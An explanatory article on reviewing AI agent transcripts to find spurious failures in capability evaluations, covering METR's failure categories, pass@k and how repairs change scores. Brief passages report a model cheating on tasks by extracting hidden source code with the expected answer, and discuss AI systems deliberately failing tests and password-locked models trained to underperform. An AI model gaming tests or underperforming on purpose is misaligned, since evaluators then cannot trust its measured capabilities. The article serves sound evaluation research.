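# Reviewing AI agent transcripts for spurious failures

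## Why can a failed run mislead an evaluator?

Transcript review is the practice of reading the record of an AI agent's attempt at a test to find out why it ended as it did. Evaluators use it mainly on failures. An agent that fails a computer security test may lack the skill, or it may have had a broken tool, too little time, or incomplete instructions. Evaluators call a failure *spurious* when it has an easy, general fix and does not show a limit of what the underlying language model can do. They repair or discount such failures before drawing conclusions from the score. The practice took shape in 2024 in the *autonomy evals guide*, a set of testing resources from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Government testers have since adopted it.

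### One run, from instruction to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do a small data analysis task unaided. The agent gets a file of a shop's orders and about a page of instructions explaining the columns, the currencies and some quirks in the data. According to the last two sentences, the agent must leave out refunded orders and write the total in euros, as a bare number, to a file called answer.txt. After the run, a grading program compares the number in that file with the correct one.

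A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The evaluator therefore puts it inside a *scaffold*, a program that builds the model's prompts, runs tools for it and manages its memory. The model running inside the scaffold is the *agent*. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent, which works out for itself how to accomplish its task, from a chatbot, which mostly uses tools to meet a user's specific requests.

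The run starts when the scaffold pastes the instructions into a template, adds a description of the available tools and sends the text to the model. The model replies with a short message about its plan and a *tool call*, which is text in a fixed format that names a command and its inputs. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command on a sealed-off computer and adds the output (here, the first ten lines of the order file) to the end of the text. The model reads the longer text and makes its next call. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The loop may take a handful of calls or thousands of steps (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*).

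Two limits on text matter here, both measured in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word. The *context window* is the amount of text the model can take in at once. If the run's history outgrows it, the scaffold has to shorten or drop something. The *token budget* is the total the model may read and write over the whole run. Dubois and colleagues allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in their worked example, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles. Some evaluations need 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, according to Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*.

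The agent in the example adds up the orders in six steps, well within its budget. It gives the total in a closing message and stops. The grading program looks for answer.txt, doesn't find it and records a zero.

The run went wrong before the model produced any output, because the scaffold had cut off the end of the task description. The missing text included the rule about refunds and the name of the answer file. The scaffold's programmer had capped task descriptions at 4,000 characters to save room in the context window, and this one was 4,200 characters long.

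### Two zeros with different causes

Another agent attempts the same task with the full instructions. It reads the rule about refunds, misunderstands how the file marks them, and writes a wrong total to answer.txt. This run also scores zero. An evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell that this run is some evidence about the model's skill at data analysis, while the earlier one is evidence about a line of code in the scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues note more generally that a low score may reflect a gap in capability or a bottleneck in the scaffold.

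The *transcript* is the record of the run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a typical one contains the initial task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their outputs. A reviewer can tell the two zero-scoring runs apart in a few minutes by reading their transcripts. In one, the instructions break off mid-sentence and the agent never mentions refunds or answer.txt. In the other, the agent repeats the refund rule correctly and then filters on the wrong column.

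This works only if the transcript contains the prompt as the model received it, and it may not. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that serves the model, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can be hard. If the evaluator's software had logged the task description from the original file rather than the prompt the model received, the reviewer would see complete instructions and an agent that ignored them, and would probably blame the model.

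The reviewer can tell from the transcript that the run did not test the skill in question. Even with the full text, the agent might still have failed by mishandling the refund column. To find out whether the agent has the skill, somebody has to repair the fault and run the task again.

Even experienced evaluators can miss faults in scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, excluded a scaffold for one of its benchmarks because of a major bug that was found only when the logs were analysed after the runs. Mohl and colleagues describe the bug as a data leak, so it would have raised scores rather than lowered them.

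### Pass rate and pass@k

Evaluators rarely rely on a single run. They give the agent many tasks, often several times each, and report a *pass rate*, the fraction of all attempts that succeeded. In the setup of Dubois and colleagues, 40 tasks with ten attempts each made 400 attempts. Truncated instructions in one task would have affected only ten attempts and lowered the pass rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. But a cap on length truncates every long description, and tasks with long descriptions probably tend to be more complicated. The resulting failures could then be concentrated among the hardest tasks, where a reader would expect to see a real limit of the agent's ability.

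The other common measure, *pass@k*, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. The evaluator runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes. For one task the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. The evaluator then averages over tasks. If an agent solves a task in 2 of 10 attempts, its pass rate there is 20%, while its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.8⁵, gives 67%; Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased.) The gap between the measures can be large in practice. Their Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 short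 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Some evaluators want to know whether an agent succeeds reliably. Kirgis and colleagues report pass∧k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For the agent with 2 successes in 10 runs, pass∧5 is zero. The same ten runs can therefore be reported as a 20% success rate, a 78% chance of at least one success in five attempts, or a 0% chance of succeeding in all five. The choice of metric changes what the evaluation measures, and evaluators should document it, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI testers.

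Pass@k gives the agent several chances, but this helps only with spurious failures that are intermittent. If a server crashes in half of all runs and the agent would otherwise always succeed, the pass rate drops to 50%, but the chance of at least one success in five runs is still about 97%. In the case of the truncated instructions, the scaffold cuts them in the same place every time, so no run succeeds. Pass@k is then zero for every k, and running a hundred attempts would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

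### What a success proves and a failure does not

Saying that a model *can* do something effectively means that it does it in at least one workable setup. One real success is enough to prove that, but a failure shows only that one setup didn't work on one occasion. The model might succeed with a better prompt, a working tool or 200 more characters of instructions.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. A failed performance does not imply that the competence is missing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts an earlier definition, under which a system has a capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it tried. The agent with the truncated instructions never tried to write answer.txt, so on this definition its failure is close to irrelevant to whether it has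 the capability. Because the definition requires reliable success, a successful run can mislead too. A single success in a hundred attempts counts in full towards pass@100, but few people would say that it shows a reliable ability.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that successes establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but failures do not establish an upper bound. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory errors, in an initial test on a security benchmark. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The initial 5% was therefore far below the model's limit. The 66-point gain does not show that the earlier failures were spurious, though, because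 Naptime took a new approach to the scaffold, which is a much larger change than repairing a cut-off prompt.

The lower bound also needs some care. Barnett and Thiergart warn that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

How much the asymmetry matters depends on what the evaluator wants the score for. A firm choosing an agent to do its bookkeeping misses a good deal if a clumsy scaffold makes a good agent fail the trial, but it gets wrong accounts if a bad agent passes. The firm may not even consider the clumsy scaffold a flaw in the test, since it plans to use that scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues likewise say that a tight token budget spoils a test of general capability but is part of what is being tested when the evaluator wants to assess one particular combination of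 model, scaffold and budget.

Safety decisions depend on what a model can do when other people use it. To justify releasing a model, a developer may offer a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart observe that such arguments often rest on the premise that a model which does not show a dangerous capability in tests probably cannot do harm with it. This premise requires an upper limit on the model's capability, and the developer's evidence for that limit is the model's failures. Suppose the invented task had been a step in a cyberattack. The evaluators would have reported that the model could not carry it out, and the first attacker whose scaffold passed on the whole prompt might have found that it could. A false success in the same test would do less harm, because it would lead to unnecessary precautions.

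Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. If they are right, transcript review cannot establish that limit either, but it can make a failure more informative. A zero is better evidence about the model when the agent had the full instructions, working tools and plenty of budget but misread the data than when the cause is unknown. This may help a great deal in assessing misuse by people, since, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, evaluators then only have to consider what humans could get the model to do. They are much less hopeful about AI systems that act on their own. Such a system might use abilities that no evaluator had found, or might fail a test on purpose, and a reviewer could easily mistake a deliberate failure for a genuine one.

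### Transcript review as part of elicitation

*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools, scaffolding or further training to bring out what a trained model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The institute's elicitation checklist includes detecting and fixing egregious failures.

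Evaluators can find spurious failures by reading the transcripts of failed runs. This can show them what to fix, such as a prompt that is losing its last two sentences, so they don't have to try new prompts blindly and see whether the score changes. The elicitation checklist in *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends reading transcripts to see how common spurious failures are and fixing them. It treats this as separate from permitting many attempts where the threat makes them relevant. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs in particular, and notes that aggregate scores can hide problems such as misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals.

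METR's guide goes further and has evaluators correct easily fixable failures during the final test, which lowers the risk of missing a capability that a little more work would have brought out. This may take considerable effort, and METR acknowledges that the result can still be wrong. The estimate of the model's capability will be too low if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure or if a reviewer mistakes a spurious failure for a real one, and too high if the reviewer dismisses a real failure as spurious.

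## Which failures count as spurious?

METR defined spurious failures in March 2024 in *Guidelines for capability elicitation*, part of its autonomy evals guide. It sorts failures by how hard they would be to remove, because it wants the final score to represent what someone could get out of the model with a plausible amount of further work. A thief who copies a model can retrain it, and users of a popular model will try many different prompts. METR also considered developers who might alter a model so that it fails the specific tasks in a test but keeps most of the underlying ability.

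Doing all of that further work before every test would be a lot of effort, so METR proposes a shortcut. Evaluators do some basic elicitation, after which the model should reliably follow instructions, use its tools in the right format and make a reasonable attempt at the goal. They then look at the failures that remain and judge which of these a bit more work would remove. The guidelines distinguish three kinds:

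- *Spurious failures* have an easy, general fix, like the cut-off instructions in the order-file example. The model may also refuse on ethical grounds, or the agent may submit an answer without checking it although it has plenty of token budget left.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill it lacks. The model may reason wrongly about a tricky technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in the run.
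- *Tradeoff failures* have an easy fix on the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks. An agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, or use one tool too often relative to another.

Evaluators correct spurious failures in the final test and let real ones stand, while tradeoff failures can go either way.

METR also counts a failure as real if a better scaffold or tool would prevent it but would take a lot of labour to find or build. By this definition, many of the GPT-4 Turbo failures that the Naptime scaffold later removed were probably real. Whether a failure is real therefore depends partly on what evaluators can easily fix at the time, and a failure may stop counting as real once somebody publishes a better scaffold.

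### Three marks

According to METR, spurious failures can make a very large difference to a score, and they have three characteristics. They are unrelated to the model's underlying level of capability. A relatively small amount of training data, a little work on the scaffold or a bug fix removes them. The fix doesn't depend on the kind of task, so one that works on some tasks will work on nearly all others.

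The cut-off instructions have all three marks. The fix is general, since it is hard to think of a task where an agent would do worse with its full instructions.

In practice, the evidence that a failure is unrelated to capability probably comes from the fix, since a reviewer can't observe this directly. If a small, general change makes the failure go away, the model presumably had the skill already.

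The guidelines don't quantify how small the change must be, but two other documents give a rough idea. METR's example protocol for testing models (METR, 2024) judges elicitation by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-4o describes simple interventions as ones that are easy to implement within a few hours. Predictability matters because evaluators can't rule out that another team will get lucky. METR notes that if a team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce large gains within a week. Evaluators only have to vouch that they know of no approach that would predictably produce such gains.

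Where the fault started also doesn't matter much. In the tests of GPT-4o, the model sometimes filled a tool call with a lot of blank space, and in one run this broke the agent completely. Although the model had produced the faulty text, METR labelled the failure spurious because a programmer could easily add error handling to the agent's tools.

### When the agent does worse than it could

METR divides spurious failures into bugs and underperformance by the agent. An agent underperforms when it does worse than it could even though nothing in the setup has broken. The cause may be the model's disposition (its habits and assumptions), its tools, or a gap in its knowledge.

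Disposition failures make up the longest part of the list. Many resemble refusals. The model declines for ethical reasons, wrongly claims that as a language model it can't use the internet, or does half the job and suggests somebody else finish it. Others come from wrong assumptions about the situation. An agent may wait for a human to approve its plan when no human is there, or decide that a task is so hard the instructions must contain a mistake. It may also give up or settle for an easier version of the task with most of its budget unused. METR also includes failures to follow simple formatting rules and fixed bad habits, such as fetching web pages with a basic command-line tool when the scaffold provides a browser.

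The GPT-4o report describes an agent that gave up abruptly. The agent had to find the word that produced a given SHA-256 hash, a code computed from a piece of text. METR describes this task as one of the easiest in the set. The agent wrote a program to try possible words, ran it once and then submitted "fence", apparently at random.

A bad habit can look like incompetence, so METR adds some tests for disposition failures. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions but has no expertise in the field or special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct the failure. Evaluators should be able to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the guidelines came out, to identify examples with high accuracy. The failure should also occur more than once, and mostly in the same direction.

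The guidelines don't include the reasoning, but it is fairly easy to guess. If a layperson can correct the mistake, the agent didn't fail for lack of expertise. If a model can learn to recognise the mistake, the agent could probably learn to avoid it. A mistake that always goes in the same direction needs only one correction. For example, a single line in the prompt might help an agent that always underestimates how hard its tasks are, but it is unlikely to help one that overestimates some tasks and underestimates others, because that agent needs better judgement. Likewise, METR lists misjudgements of how many tokens an approach will use as real failures if they go in different directions.

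So a reviewer can't really tell from a single transcript whether a failure is a disposition failure. Someone has to look for the same mistake in other runs.

The guidelines give no separate examples of tooling failures. The blank-space fault seems to qualify, and so does the agent's failure to check its answer before submitting, since a programmer could make the scaffold display the remaining budget and remind the agent to check.

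Knowledge failures are spurious if the same short text, added to every prompt, would prevent them. METR mentions the current date, how the scaffold and tools work, and what language models are generally good and bad at. If the agent lacks a fact or hint that matters only for a particular task, the failure is real. An agent that gets a deadline wrong because it believes the year is 2023 has failed spuriously, while one that doesn't know how a certain tax rule treats refunds has really failed. A single sentence would have helped either agent, but an evaluator who wrote a special hint for every task would be doing part of the agent's work.

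Underperformance counts as a tradeoff when correcting it might make the agent worse elsewhere. If an agent drops every approach at the first setback, the evaluators can tell it to persist, but then it may use up its budget on approaches that won't work. METR lists both faults as tradeoffs. Another is writing a large block of code all at once when it would be better to build and test it in pieces. These failures follow a clear pattern, but it isn't clear whether the model can learn when each behavior is appropriate, and a crude instruction may just replace one error with another. METR's list also has an entry for overcorrections.

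### Bugs

Bugs can occur in the agent, the task or the infrastructure that runs the evaluation. *Agent bugs* include the cut-off task description, a prompt that gives the wrong syntax for a tool, tools that don't work properly, and crashes.

*Task bugs* include a scoring program that marks right answers wrong, a missing file, and a free online service that has shut down. Ambiguous instructions also count if the agent interprets them reasonably and gets a low score for it. So do tasks that are harder for the agent than for the people whose attempts set the difficulty rating. For example, those people may have unknowingly relied on information the agent can't access, or a website may detect that the agent is a program and block it.

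*Infrastructure bugs* are faults such as a crashed run, a token or time limit set to the wrong value, or a sandbox (the sealed-off environment the agent works in) that is stricter than the evaluators intended. Delays can also cause them. If the scaffold has to queue for access to the model while the agent is doing something interactive, what the agent was working on may expire before its next action arrives.

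METR always treats bugs as spurious, but treats underperformance as spurious only if it has a universal fix. METR's guidelines give little justification for this distinction, but it makes sense. A bug makes the test differ from the one the evaluators designed, and fixing it restores the intended test. Fixing a scoring program that rejects correct answers, for example, involves no tradeoff, because no other task benefits from the error. Changing an agent's habits or tools can involve a tradeoff, because a setting that causes failure on one task may be sensible for most others.

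Whether an apparent bug counts as one depends partly on whether the fix generalises. Suppose the agent's browsing tool fails to display an important part of a web page. The programmer may only be able to fix this with extra code for that particular site. A tool full of such special cases would be overfitted, meaning that it would work well on the tasks the evaluators had looked at and no better on new ones. METR says that evaluators should treat a fault as underperformance to the extent that fixing it risks overfitting, and it lists the browsing example under tradeoffs.

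### Running out of tokens or context

A run that ends because the agent used up its token budget or filled its context window can belong to any of the categories.

The failure is spurious if the evaluators set the limit wrongly. METR recommends a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a programmer who charges $50 an hour needs eight hours, the agent should get at least $800 worth of computation. Accidentally entering a tenth of that would be an infrastructure bug. Evaluators can also check the limit afterwards by looking at how the score rises with the number of tokens. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because the scaffold used more tokens per action than usual. The score improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so the limit probably caused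 few of the remaining failures.

Tradeoffs arise from how scaffolds save space. In some scaffolds, the model replaces older parts of the history with a summary of its progress. An instruction to write shorter summaries would help keep them from filling the context window, but would make them more likely to leave out something the agent needs later. The scaffold in the GPT-4o tests used a simpler method, cutting out the middle of a long history. According to METR, it always kept the task instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones, which would have prevented the fault in the order-file example. It could still remove a result from the middle of the run that the agent needed at the end, and METR classifies that kind of loss as a tradeoff too.

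Finally, some tasks are so long that it is hard to fit the state of the work and the lessons of earlier steps into the context window, even in compressed form. METR counts this as a real failure because there is no obvious fix. A newer model with a larger window might succeed, but that would be a difference in capability between the models.

### Four invented failures

METR's definitions suggest an order for the reviewer's questions, though METR doesn't prescribe one. The reviewer first checks whether the setup worked as its designers intended. If it did, the reviewer looks for an easy fix, then asks whether that fix would do harm on other tasks. The four runs below are variations on the shop's order file.

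In one example of a spurious failure, the agent reads the file, writes a sensible plan and asks whether to go ahead, but no human is watching and the run ends at its time limit. The setup worked as intended. An easy fix is to tell the agent in the prompt that nobody will reply and that it should carry on alone, which should be harmless on any task the agent has to do without help. Since the failure concerns the model's disposition, the reviewer also applies the additional tests. Anybody can see what went wrong without knowing about data analysis, and a model could surely learn to spot it. The reviewer then searches the other transcripts and finds that the agent stopped to ask permission in nine more runs and never pressed on when the instructions told it to wait.

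Another agent calculates the correct total and writes it to answer.txt as "1204,50", with the decimal comma common in much of Europe. The instructions just ask for a bare number in euros, but the grading program accepts only a decimal point. The agent interpreted an ambiguous instruction reasonably and got no credit, so this is a task bug and counts as spurious without further checks. If the instructions had specified a decimal point, the agent would have broken a simple formatting rule. That would be a disposition failure, and the reviewer would need to check whether it recurred.

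The task may also require the agent to convert some orders from Swedish kronor at the exchange rate for a certain day. The agent can search the web, but it uses a rate from memory and ends up with a total that is 4% too high. Nothing in the setup broke. An instruction to look up every figure would have fixed this run. On a task that involves hundreds of familiar facts, however, the same instruction could use up the whole budget on pointless searches. METR lists both guessing at unknown facts and looking up known ones as tradeoffs, so this failure is a tradeoff as well. (A reviewer who believed that a narrower rule, such as looking up anything that changes daily, would work on every task might call it spurious.)

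In the last run, the shop wants to know how much a December discount campaign added to its sales. The agent compares December with November and attributes the whole increase to the discount, although people usually buy more before Christmas. The reviewer should classify this failure as real. The agent had complete instructions, working tools and half its budget left. A hint about Christmas would solve the problem, but it would be specific to this task, and general advice to consider other explanations probably wouldn't be enough. A person with no feeling for statistics might not notice the mistake either.

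### Informed guesses

METR acknowledged that it had little evidence for these categories. It based them on its experience of which failures seemed more or less tractable. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the method, and had not confirmed experimentally that the types of failure were natural clusters or behaved as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

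The guidelines suggest that evaluators check the whole procedure by trying it on a reference model such as GPT-4 and seeing whether the score is reasonable. METR planned to do a full trial run and then specify what score to expect. It also proposed a test with a *password-locked* model, which developers have trained to perform below its ability unless it is given a certain password. If evaluators can recognise and correct failures of disposition, the lock should not change the final score. METR didn't strictly require this test.

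Later in 2024, METR applied the categories to failed runs by the GPT-4o agent. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each run, and METR then labelled it as spurious, real or a tradeoff. This work used the categories but hardly tested them. One small experiment gave some support to the idea that a model can identify simple faults. The agent sometimes jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support, and GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised this in all 20 cases METR gave it. But every case contained the fault, so the experiment didn't measure how often GPT-4 Turbo would raise a false alarm. A more direct test of the categories would be to make some supposedly universal fixes and measure whether scores rise on very different tasks.

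METR doesn't appear to have revised the classification since. The 2024 material in METR's *Resources* is version 0.1, and METR hoped to improve it in explicitly numbered versions. METR's *Updates* and *Notes*, which both run to November 2026, include no new version and no test of the categories. This is fairly weak evidence, because the list of updates doesn't include the original guidelines either.

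METR still uses the term, but more loosely. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR attributes spurious failures to broken tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed the agent could do things its setup didn't allow. In the 2024 classification these would be task bugs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR page with its current measurements, uses the term for problems that evaluators address by adjusting the agent on a small development set before the main test. It mentions broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and insufficient token budgets separately, although in 2024 METR would have counted these as spurious too.

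## What happens to the score once a spurious failure is found?

Under METR's procedure, evaluators who find a spurious failure in the final test either repair the run or credit it as a success, rather than leaving it in the results as a zero. How far the score rises depends on which they choose. Much of the work comes before the final test, when the evaluators should remove the common faults.

### From the development set to the test set

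Evaluators improve the agent on a *development set* of tasks and keep a separate *test set* for the final score, so that overfitting doesn't inflate it. METR's example protocol suggests starting with the public part of its task suite for development and the non-public part for testing.

The evaluators run the agent on the development set and identify the most important causes of failure. They fix every spurious failure. For real failures and tradeoffs, they train the model further or improve the scaffold, taking care not to overfit the agent to these tasks. Then they repeat the process. According to METR, they can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and addressed every major type of failure. They can also stop after addressing the five biggest causes, if new types of failure keep appearing as the old ones go away.

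At this stage the evaluators may also decide to patch over a type of failure that isn't spurious, such as running out of tokens because the agent checks every step. They then have to do this in both sets, which commits them to the decision before they know how it will affect the final score.

Next, the evaluators run the agent on the test set. Someone reads every run that scored below the maximum and writes down why the agent failed. In the order-file example, they might write that the scaffold cut off the end of the instructions, so the agent never saw the name of the answer file. The evaluators then patch the spurious failures, along with any other types they had already decided to patch, and leave the rest as failures.

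### Ways to treat a spurious failure

METR allows three treatments. The first is to fix the underlying problem and rerun the task. In the order-file example, the programmer would raise the cap on task descriptions and the agent would start again from the beginning. This gives fairly direct evidence, since the agent has to succeed by itself, but it requires another full run.

Occasionally, evaluators have to rerun the whole evaluation. Eight days after METR first got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it learned that a bug might have affected the model and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. The main results in its report all date from after this warning, and METR shared a preliminary version of the report with OpenAI two days after the warning.

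The evaluators can also patch a failed run and let it continue. METR tried this in 2024 on ten runs in which the GPT-4o agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. The researchers rewound the environment to the point of failure, sampled several possible next actions from the model and chose the first one that didn't contain the mistake. They then continued the run, repeating the process whenever the mistake came back. Choosing the first acceptable action rather than the best one limits how much the reviewer's skill affects the run. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent kept repeating nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens.

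Finally, the evaluators can count the run as a success. This makes sense if the agent had practically finished, as when the grading program rejected a correct total because of a decimal comma. It is much harder to defend in the example with the cut-off instructions, because nobody knows whether the agent would have handled the refunds correctly. METR's guidelines permit all three treatments for any spurious failure and don't explain when to choose each one.

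Many evaluators instead exclude the affected runs or tasks and calculate the score from the rest. METR filtered out the GPT-4o runs that had crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, fewer than 3% of the total. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on a benchmark of 500 real software problems, Epoch leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems, a practice it describes as fairly common among AI developers. The published scores used 477 of the problems for GPT-5 and 489 for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic later fixed the remaining problems and used all 500.

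Evaluation software may exclude runs before any reviewer has looked at them. *Scoring Policy*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how this works in Inspect, the institute's program for running evaluations. Suppose a model gets one task right and another wrong. On a third task the scoring code crashes, and on a fourth a separate grading model returns an unreadable verdict. If the evaluator has set Inspect to continue after errors, it reports an accuracy of 1/2, because it leaves out the two tasks without a readable verdict. The evaluator can also have Inspect score the partial work from runs that crash midway. If the third run had crashed midway and its partial work had been scored as wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3.

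Inspect normally counts refusals and incorrectly formatted answers as failures when calculating the score, because the tested model produced them. METR treats ethical refusals and simple formatting mistakes as spurious, so evaluators who follow its guidelines could report a higher score for the same runs.

### How the treatment changes the score

Let p be the share of runs that succeeded, s the share that failed spuriously and r the share that really failed, so that p + s + r = 1. Let q be the success rate that the evaluators credit to the spurious runs. Then

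adjusted score = p + s·q

Suppose that 100 runs produce 30 successes, 20 spurious failures and 50 real failures. If the evaluators keep counting the spurious failures as failures, the score is 30%. If they count them all as successes, the score is 50%. Every other treatment gives a score in between.

If they rerun the 20 tasks once and the agent succeeds at its old rate of 30%, they gain six successes and the score becomes 36%. The old rate is a cautious assumption, because it includes the runs that the fault spoiled. It may be fairer to assume the success rate of the 80 runs that the fault didn't affect, which is 37.5% (30 of 80). At that rate, the reruns would add 7.5 successes on average, for a score of 37.5%.

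Exclusion gives exactly the same number, since it divides the 30 successes by the 80 remaining runs:

p / (p + r) = 30/80 = 37.5%

If q = p/(p + r), then p + s·q simplifies to p/(p + r). Leaving a run out therefore has the same effect on the score as assuming it would have done as well as the average of the others, so it isn't a neutral choice.

Leaving faults uncorrected also distorts scores, and this matters most for agents that are nearly perfect. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which scores level off at 98% because some tasks are broken or unfair. Using it to measure how long a task models can complete 99% of the time would give a result of zero for every model.

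### How many repaired runs would have succeeded?

The right value of q has to be measured, and it may vary a lot between faults. In the small GPT-4o experiment it was 0.4. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) suggests that it can be much lower.

Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, under six settings for computing resources. In the strictest setting, the system killed a run as soon as it exceeded the memory specified for its task, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of the tasks. Allowing three times the specified resources reduced this to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't clearly change. Anthropic argues that most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't heading toward a correct solution.

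The scores alone are weak evidence for this. Even if 37.5% of the repaired runs had succeeded, the overall score would have risen by only about 1.4 points (3.7 × 0.375), and Anthropic puts the ordinary statistical uncertainty at 1 to 2 points. However, Anthropic reports that it also observed the pattern in its data.

When Anthropic removed the resource limits entirely, errors fell by another 1.6 points but successes rose by almost 4 points. Repairs alone can't explain this, because q can't be more than 1, so repairing 1.6% of the runs can add at most 1.6 points. Anthropic found that the extra resources let the agent use approaches that would not have worked before, such as installing large software packages. If a fix raises the score by more than the share of spurious failures, and the difference is too large to be chance, the fix has probably also made the test easier.

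Automatic reruns can distort the score more subtly. Inspect can retry a crashed task a set number of times. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if only certain kinds of input trigger the crash, the agent gets more attempts at those inputs and may be more likely to succeed on them. Suppose an agent crashes whenever it loads the whole order file into memory, an approach that also tends to produce wrong totals. If Inspect retries until a run finishes, it will mostly keep the attempts in which the agent chose a better approach. UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards whether results on the retried tasks differ significantly from results on the rest.

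### What a wrong label does

So far the reviewer has labelled every failure correctly. Now suppose the reviewer labels 10 of the 50 real failures as spurious, so s is 30% and r is 40%. Excluding the failures labelled spurious then gives a score of 30/70, or 42.9%, and counting them as successes gives 60%. The table also shows the opposite mistake, in which the reviewer labels 10 of the 20 spurious failures as real.

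| Treatment | Correct labels | 10 real failures labelled spurious | 10 spurious failures labelled real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as failures | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Rerun once, with 30% succeeding | 36% | 39% | 33% |
| Exclude | 37.5% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Count as successes | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Counting runs as successes is the method most sensitive to labelling mistakes, because each real failure that the reviewer mislabels as spurious adds a full point. Rerunning is safer because an agent that lacks the necessary skill will usually fail again, so the real increase from mislabelled runs may well be smaller than the 3 points in the table.

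Reruns still give the agent additional chances, though. If a very lenient reviewer called all 70 failures spurious, either excluding them or counting them as successes would produce a score of 100%. Rerunning all 70 once would produce 51%, assuming the agent has a 30% chance of passing each task. This is the agent's pass@2, but the evaluators would report it as an ordinary pass rate.

### When the faults cluster in long tasks

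Exclusion works well if the faults strike at random. It can be misleading if they mostly affect long, hard tasks.

Suppose that half of the 100 runs in the example were on short tasks and half on long ones, and that all 20 spurious failures were on long tasks. The 50 short runs produced 27 successes and 23 real failures, while the 50 long runs produced 3 successes, 27 real failures and the 20 spurious ones. On long tasks, the agent succeeded in 3 of the 30 runs that the fault didn't affect, or 10%. Fixing the fault in the other 20 would probably add about two successes, bringing the score to about 32%.

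Exclusion would still give 37.5%, because this amounts to assuming that the missing long runs would have succeeded at the average rate of the remaining runs, which are mostly short. Long tasks made up half of the original test but only three eighths of what remains, so the test has become easier. The evaluators could correct for this by calculating separate success rates for short and long tasks (54% and 10%) and giving each its original weight, which brings the score back to 32%. But they need some usable long runs to do this.

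METR (2026) ran into this problem when it measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. These runs were not spurious failures, but discarding them had the same effect on the mix of tasks, and several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. With these runs discarded, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

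Spurious failures plausibly often cluster in this way, since a long run has more steps at which something can break. Some evidence suggests that demanding tasks are more exposed. Anthropic found a 6-point gap between the strictest and most generous resource settings on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, increasing the memory fivefold added only 1.54 points.

Broken tasks are also common among those that look hardest. Epoch AI identified 85 problems in SWE-bench Verified that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid. From this, it estimated an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. A problem whose tests reject correct solutions will look hard even if it is easy, so some of these problems might be easy once repaired. Excluding them rather than repairing them could then make the score too low.

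### Checks on the evaluators

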